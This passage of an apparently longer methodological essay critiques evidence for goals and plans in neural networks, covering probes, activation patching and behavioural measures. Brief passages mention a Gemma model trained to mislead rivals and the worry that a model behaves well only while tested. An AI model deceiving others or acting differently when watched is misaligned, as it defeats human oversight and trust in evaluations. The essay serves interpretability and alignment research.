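The researchers varied the decoder's size to check whether it was solving the grid itself. If it were, they argue, larger decoders should consistently do better, but the four-layer decoder was worse than the two-layer one at predicting moves after the reasoning. The one-layer decoder also predicted the first move well above chance, at 45.5% before the reasoning and 50.6% after it, so the first-move scores are less likely to depend on elaborate computation in the decoder. The evidence is weaker for longer sequences, because a four-layer decoder trained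 on only 3,000 runs may overfit and do worse whatever method it has learned.

Varying the decoder's size also cannot replace an untrained copy, because it changes how much the decoder can compute but not where its information comes from. Even the smallest decoder may be getting the goal's direction from prompt information that random layers would also preserve. The untrained copy would test this if it received the same grids and the decoder still had to predict the trained model's moves. Using the untrained copy's own moves as labels would be unfair, because no decoder could predict such nearly random moves.

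A decoder trained on the text of the grid would be a useful third comparison. It might predict the trained model's moves very well, because those moves are mostly optimal and a standard search program can find the optimal moves. The best place to look for a plan is therefore where the grid doesn't determine the route, such as a grid with two equally short routes. If a decoder could predict which route the trained model would take from that model's vectors, but not from the text or the untrained copy's vectors, it would have found something about the model's own choice.

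### Moving the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these vectors. They took pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They used activation patching, which means they ran the model on one grid while replacing some of its vectors with those from the other. They patched layers 7, 15 and 23 one at a time, at the grid symbols and at the tokens before and after the reasoning. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 runs.

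Patching all layers at once did change the model's move. The main text limits this effect to the grid symbols and the token just before the answer, but the appendix describes patching across all layers as always effective. In a control where both grids called for the same move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply damage the model.

The success of replacing vectors in all layers only confirms that the move depends on the prompt, which was already clear from the model's behaviour. Information about the grid reaches later tokens only through the vectors at its symbols, so replacing those vectors in every layer amounts to replacing the grid in the prompt. At the token just before the answer, replacing the vectors in every layer also replaces the one from which the model computes its answer.

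The failed edits to single layers are not good evidence that the model ignores the decoded map either, because later tokens can still read the original grid from the other layers. Li and colleagues had to repeat their edits in successive layers of Othello-GPT for the same reason. Arghal and colleagues accept that a causal link has not yet been established. Their probes show that the prompt goal can be decoded near the end of the prompt, but not that the model uses what they decode there.

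### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

An earlier study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), went further. It examined a Sokoban-playing network rather than a language model. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards over 250 million moves, without a built-in planning procedure or model of the game. It has three layers that combine an LSTM with convolutional filters, and it updates each layer three times before every move.

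Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things from them: from which direction the player would next step onto the square, if ever, and in which direction a box would next be pushed off it. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the probe's answers of a given kind that are right, with recall R, the share of the true cases that it finds:

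F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A probe on one square of the third layer scored 0.85 for the player and 0.87 for the boxes, averaged over the five possible answers. Probes on one square of the raw board scored only 0.23 and 0.25, but they had no information about the surrounding squares, which convolutional filters bring into the network's activations. When the probes for the player received a 3×3 patch, the raw-board score doubled to 0.46, while the network's rose only to 0.90. A larger patch might have raised the raw-board score further.

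The main comparison is therefore with the raw board, not a random network. A random network would have been a useful baseline because its filters also spread information across the board. A probe on it would have to predict the trained network's moves, as with GPT-OSS. Bush and colleagues come closest to this by probing the network at intervals during training. The scores rose mostly early in training, but the labels at each stage came from the network's behaviour at that stage. The early scores could therefore be low partly because a barely trained network's moves are hard to predict.

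Bush and colleagues got better evidence by making the network wait. For five steps the board did not change, yet the decoded plans became more accurate with each update. Part of this improvement might come from information spreading further across the board, which random filters could also do. But the network's play improved as well. In one set of puzzles, the nearest push blocks a corridor that the player must later enter. To solve at least half of them, the network needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was fourteen. One would expect this if the network was searching backwards from the far end of the corridor.

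Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. Let g be the network's 32 numbers for a square and w the probe's direction for one of its answers, such as "the player will step here from the left". The edit is

g′ = g + w

The test used 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. Without edits, the network chose the short route. The edits added the "never" direction along the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the network then solved by the long route.

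| Edited layer | Player, probe's directions | Player, random directions | Box, probe's directions | Box, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions came from untrained probes on the trained network. They worked surprisingly often for the player, presumably because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the network avoid it, but the results varied widely between probes. The trained probe's directions did much better, especially in the third layer. Bush and colleagues also edited plans in 200 puzzles that the network could not solve without waiting. Some edits enabled it to solve them immediately, which random damage would rarely do.

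The same network also shows how a plan differs from a standing goal. Its plans varied between puzzles, which gave the probes variation to predict, but its goal of putting boxes on targets stayed the same, and none of the probes measured it. The evidence for that goal comes from what the plans had in common. Even when Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board, the network still formed routes from the boxes to the targets.

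### Choosing a control for a standing goal

A standing goal gives every input to one model the same label, so the label's entropy is zero. No probe on that model can therefore provide evidence of the goal, however high its score.

One way round this is to label the situations in which the goal would matter. For an assistant that favours one brand, these would be conversations about products the brand sells. This label varies, but it describes the conversation rather than the model's goal. A probe could predict it from the wording, as the probes for a user's age or education probably did. Even if a probe did better on the pretrained model than on a random one, the result would show that training taught the model to recognise the topic, not that the model has the goal of promoting the brand.

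The alternative is to vary the goal across models. A researcher trains some copies of a model to favour the brand, leaves others without that training, and labels each vector by the kind of model that produced it. The fitting control is then the same model just before the training that instilled the goal. Let S(w₀) be the score with random weights, S(w₁) the score after ordinary pretraining and S(w₂) the score after the goal training. A comparison with the random network measures

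S(w₂) − S(w₀) = [S(w₁) − S(w₀)] + [S(w₂) − S(w₁)]

Only the difference between the scores before and after the goal training reflects that training. Suppose a probe for conversations about the brand's products scores 0.50 on the random network, 0.90 on the pretrained model and 0.91 after the goal training. The goal training raised the score by only 0.01, so citing the full gain of 0.41 over the random network would make the evidence for a goal look much stronger than it is.

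This control still leaves an ambiguity, because any further training changes a model's vectors. A better design also gives some copies the same amount of training on similar conversations that favour no brand. It needs several models of each kind, because each label now applies to a whole model rather than to an input. With only one of each, a probe may separate their vectors perfectly using an accidental difference, and adding thousands of prompts doesn't fix this. If the goal training makes no difference to a chosen score, the probability that all m goal-trained models rank above all m others is 1 divided by (2m choose m), which is 1 in 2 for one model of each kind and 1 in 20 for three.

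Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model for misleading rivals. This rule stayed the same across trials, but his probes decoded the bit or the prescribed answer, which both varied from trial to trial, so a perfect score on either did not identify the rule. Finding out what the reward training added would require comparing the trained model with a control, Gemma before that training, on the same prompts. A Gemma model given the rule in its instructions would be a useful third case, since it behaves similarly but gets its goal from the prompt.

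It can be hard to tell a prompt goal from a standing one by behaviour alone. Some of Arghal and colleagues' grids had a key but no door, so the key was useless. GPT-OSS picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few non-optimal moves went towards it. They conjecture that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. But their prompt also explained how keys work and stressed that the model needed the key before it could open a door, so the attraction could come from the prompt. Replacing "key" with an invented word, under the same rules, would help to separate the two explanations. If the attraction disappeared, the explanation from training would be more plausible.

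### A thousand small networks

Testing for standing goals requires labels that vary across models. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and treated the task as the network's goal. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but neither kind did better than chance.

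Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. Many different weight settings can achieve the same goal, so there may be no shared feature for a probe to find. They add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse might look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow.

The experiment amounts to a tie between trained and random networks, because a probe on the starting weights, before the network has learned its task, would also perform at chance. But each trained network did learn to perform its task, so the tie can't show that training left no trace of the task.

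A tiny network shows how a probe on weights can miss a goal. Suppose the network has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx for an input x. One task requires a positive output for positive x, and the other requires a negative one. The weights a = 2 and b = 0.5 solve the first task, but so do a = −2 and b = −0.5. The second task is solved by a = 2 and b = −0.5, or by a = −2 and b = 0.5. No linear probe on a and b can separate the tasks, because the answer depends on whether the signs match. With many weights, a nonlinear probe may need far more than 1,000 networks to learn the pattern. Yet anyone can tell which task a network solves by giving it the input 1 and checking the sign of the output.

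Probing weights is thus a much harder test than probing the vectors that networks produce from the same inputs. The null result may also have a simpler explanation. If one function solves both tasks, networks trained on different tasks may compute much the same thing. Running each network on the other task's data would show whether they do.

### Attributing goals from behaviour

Many philosophers would say that the inside of the network is the wrong place to look for goals. Interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has a goal if attributing that goal is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. An interpretationist can accept that no probe separates the thousand networks and still attribute different goals to them if they behave differently. Nor would a successful probe establish a goal if the model's behaviour did not fit it. On this view, a tie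 between a random and a pretrained encoder has little bearing on whether the pretrained model has goals. The relevant difference is in how the two models behave, since the random model's moves are no better than guesses.

Behavioural measures make the comparison with random behaviour explicit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how far a model uses its abilities towards a goal that the prompt gives it. Their measure is

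GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

The best result a model could achieve is estimated from its performance on separate parts of the task. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks, and random choices give 14 cm on average. If the model could reach 18 cm by making full use of its measuring ability but reaches 17 cm, it scores 0.75, because it gained 3 of the possible 4 cm. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has. Most of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. They typically estimated a block's height well when that was the whole task, but not carefully enough when it was one step in a larger task.

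The formula has the same form as Garg's normalised probe score, with random behaviour in place of the input floor. It applies to prompt goals, because the researcher has to know the goal in advance to score the results. To use it for a standing goal, the researcher would have to guess the goal and then find tasks on which that goal makes a difference.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical of behavioural measures. They consider a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the agent pursues that goal predicts the behaviour well. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that searches for cheese does no better than one that wanders at random. Everitt and colleagues' formula, at least, is undefined here, because the best result equals the random one and the denominator is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that this approach could in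 theory deal with such cases.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A tennis player who wants to win may behave like one who wants to win by a certain margin, and a mouse that wants cheese may behave like one that wants any food. Both descriptions predict the behaviour equally well until a situation arises where the two goals would lead to different actions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a chosen model fits the system, not an objective property of the system. They would rather study how such behaviour emerges in simulations with several agents.

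Probes have this problem too, because their labels are ambiguous in the same way. If G is always the only exit from a grid, "heads for G" and "heads for the exit" label every example identically, just as the true answer and the prescribed answer were the same when Gemma spoke to allies. Either kind of evidence can distinguish candidate goals only in situations where the goals would lead to different behavior. An interpretationist may be content to leave the choice open where no such situation could arise. This would not satisfy someone who worries that a model behaves well only while people are testing it, because the goals would then lead to different behavior only in situations the researcher has not observed.

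Internal evidence can help assess claims about a model's goals, though it doesn't settle what a goal is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both internal representations and dispositions to act, and editing a network's state can reveal a disposition that ordinary tests do not. The Sokoban network never took the long route in those puzzles until Bush and colleagues changed its plan. An interpretationist has to count the resulting behaviour, but Bush and colleagues found out how to produce it by probing the network.
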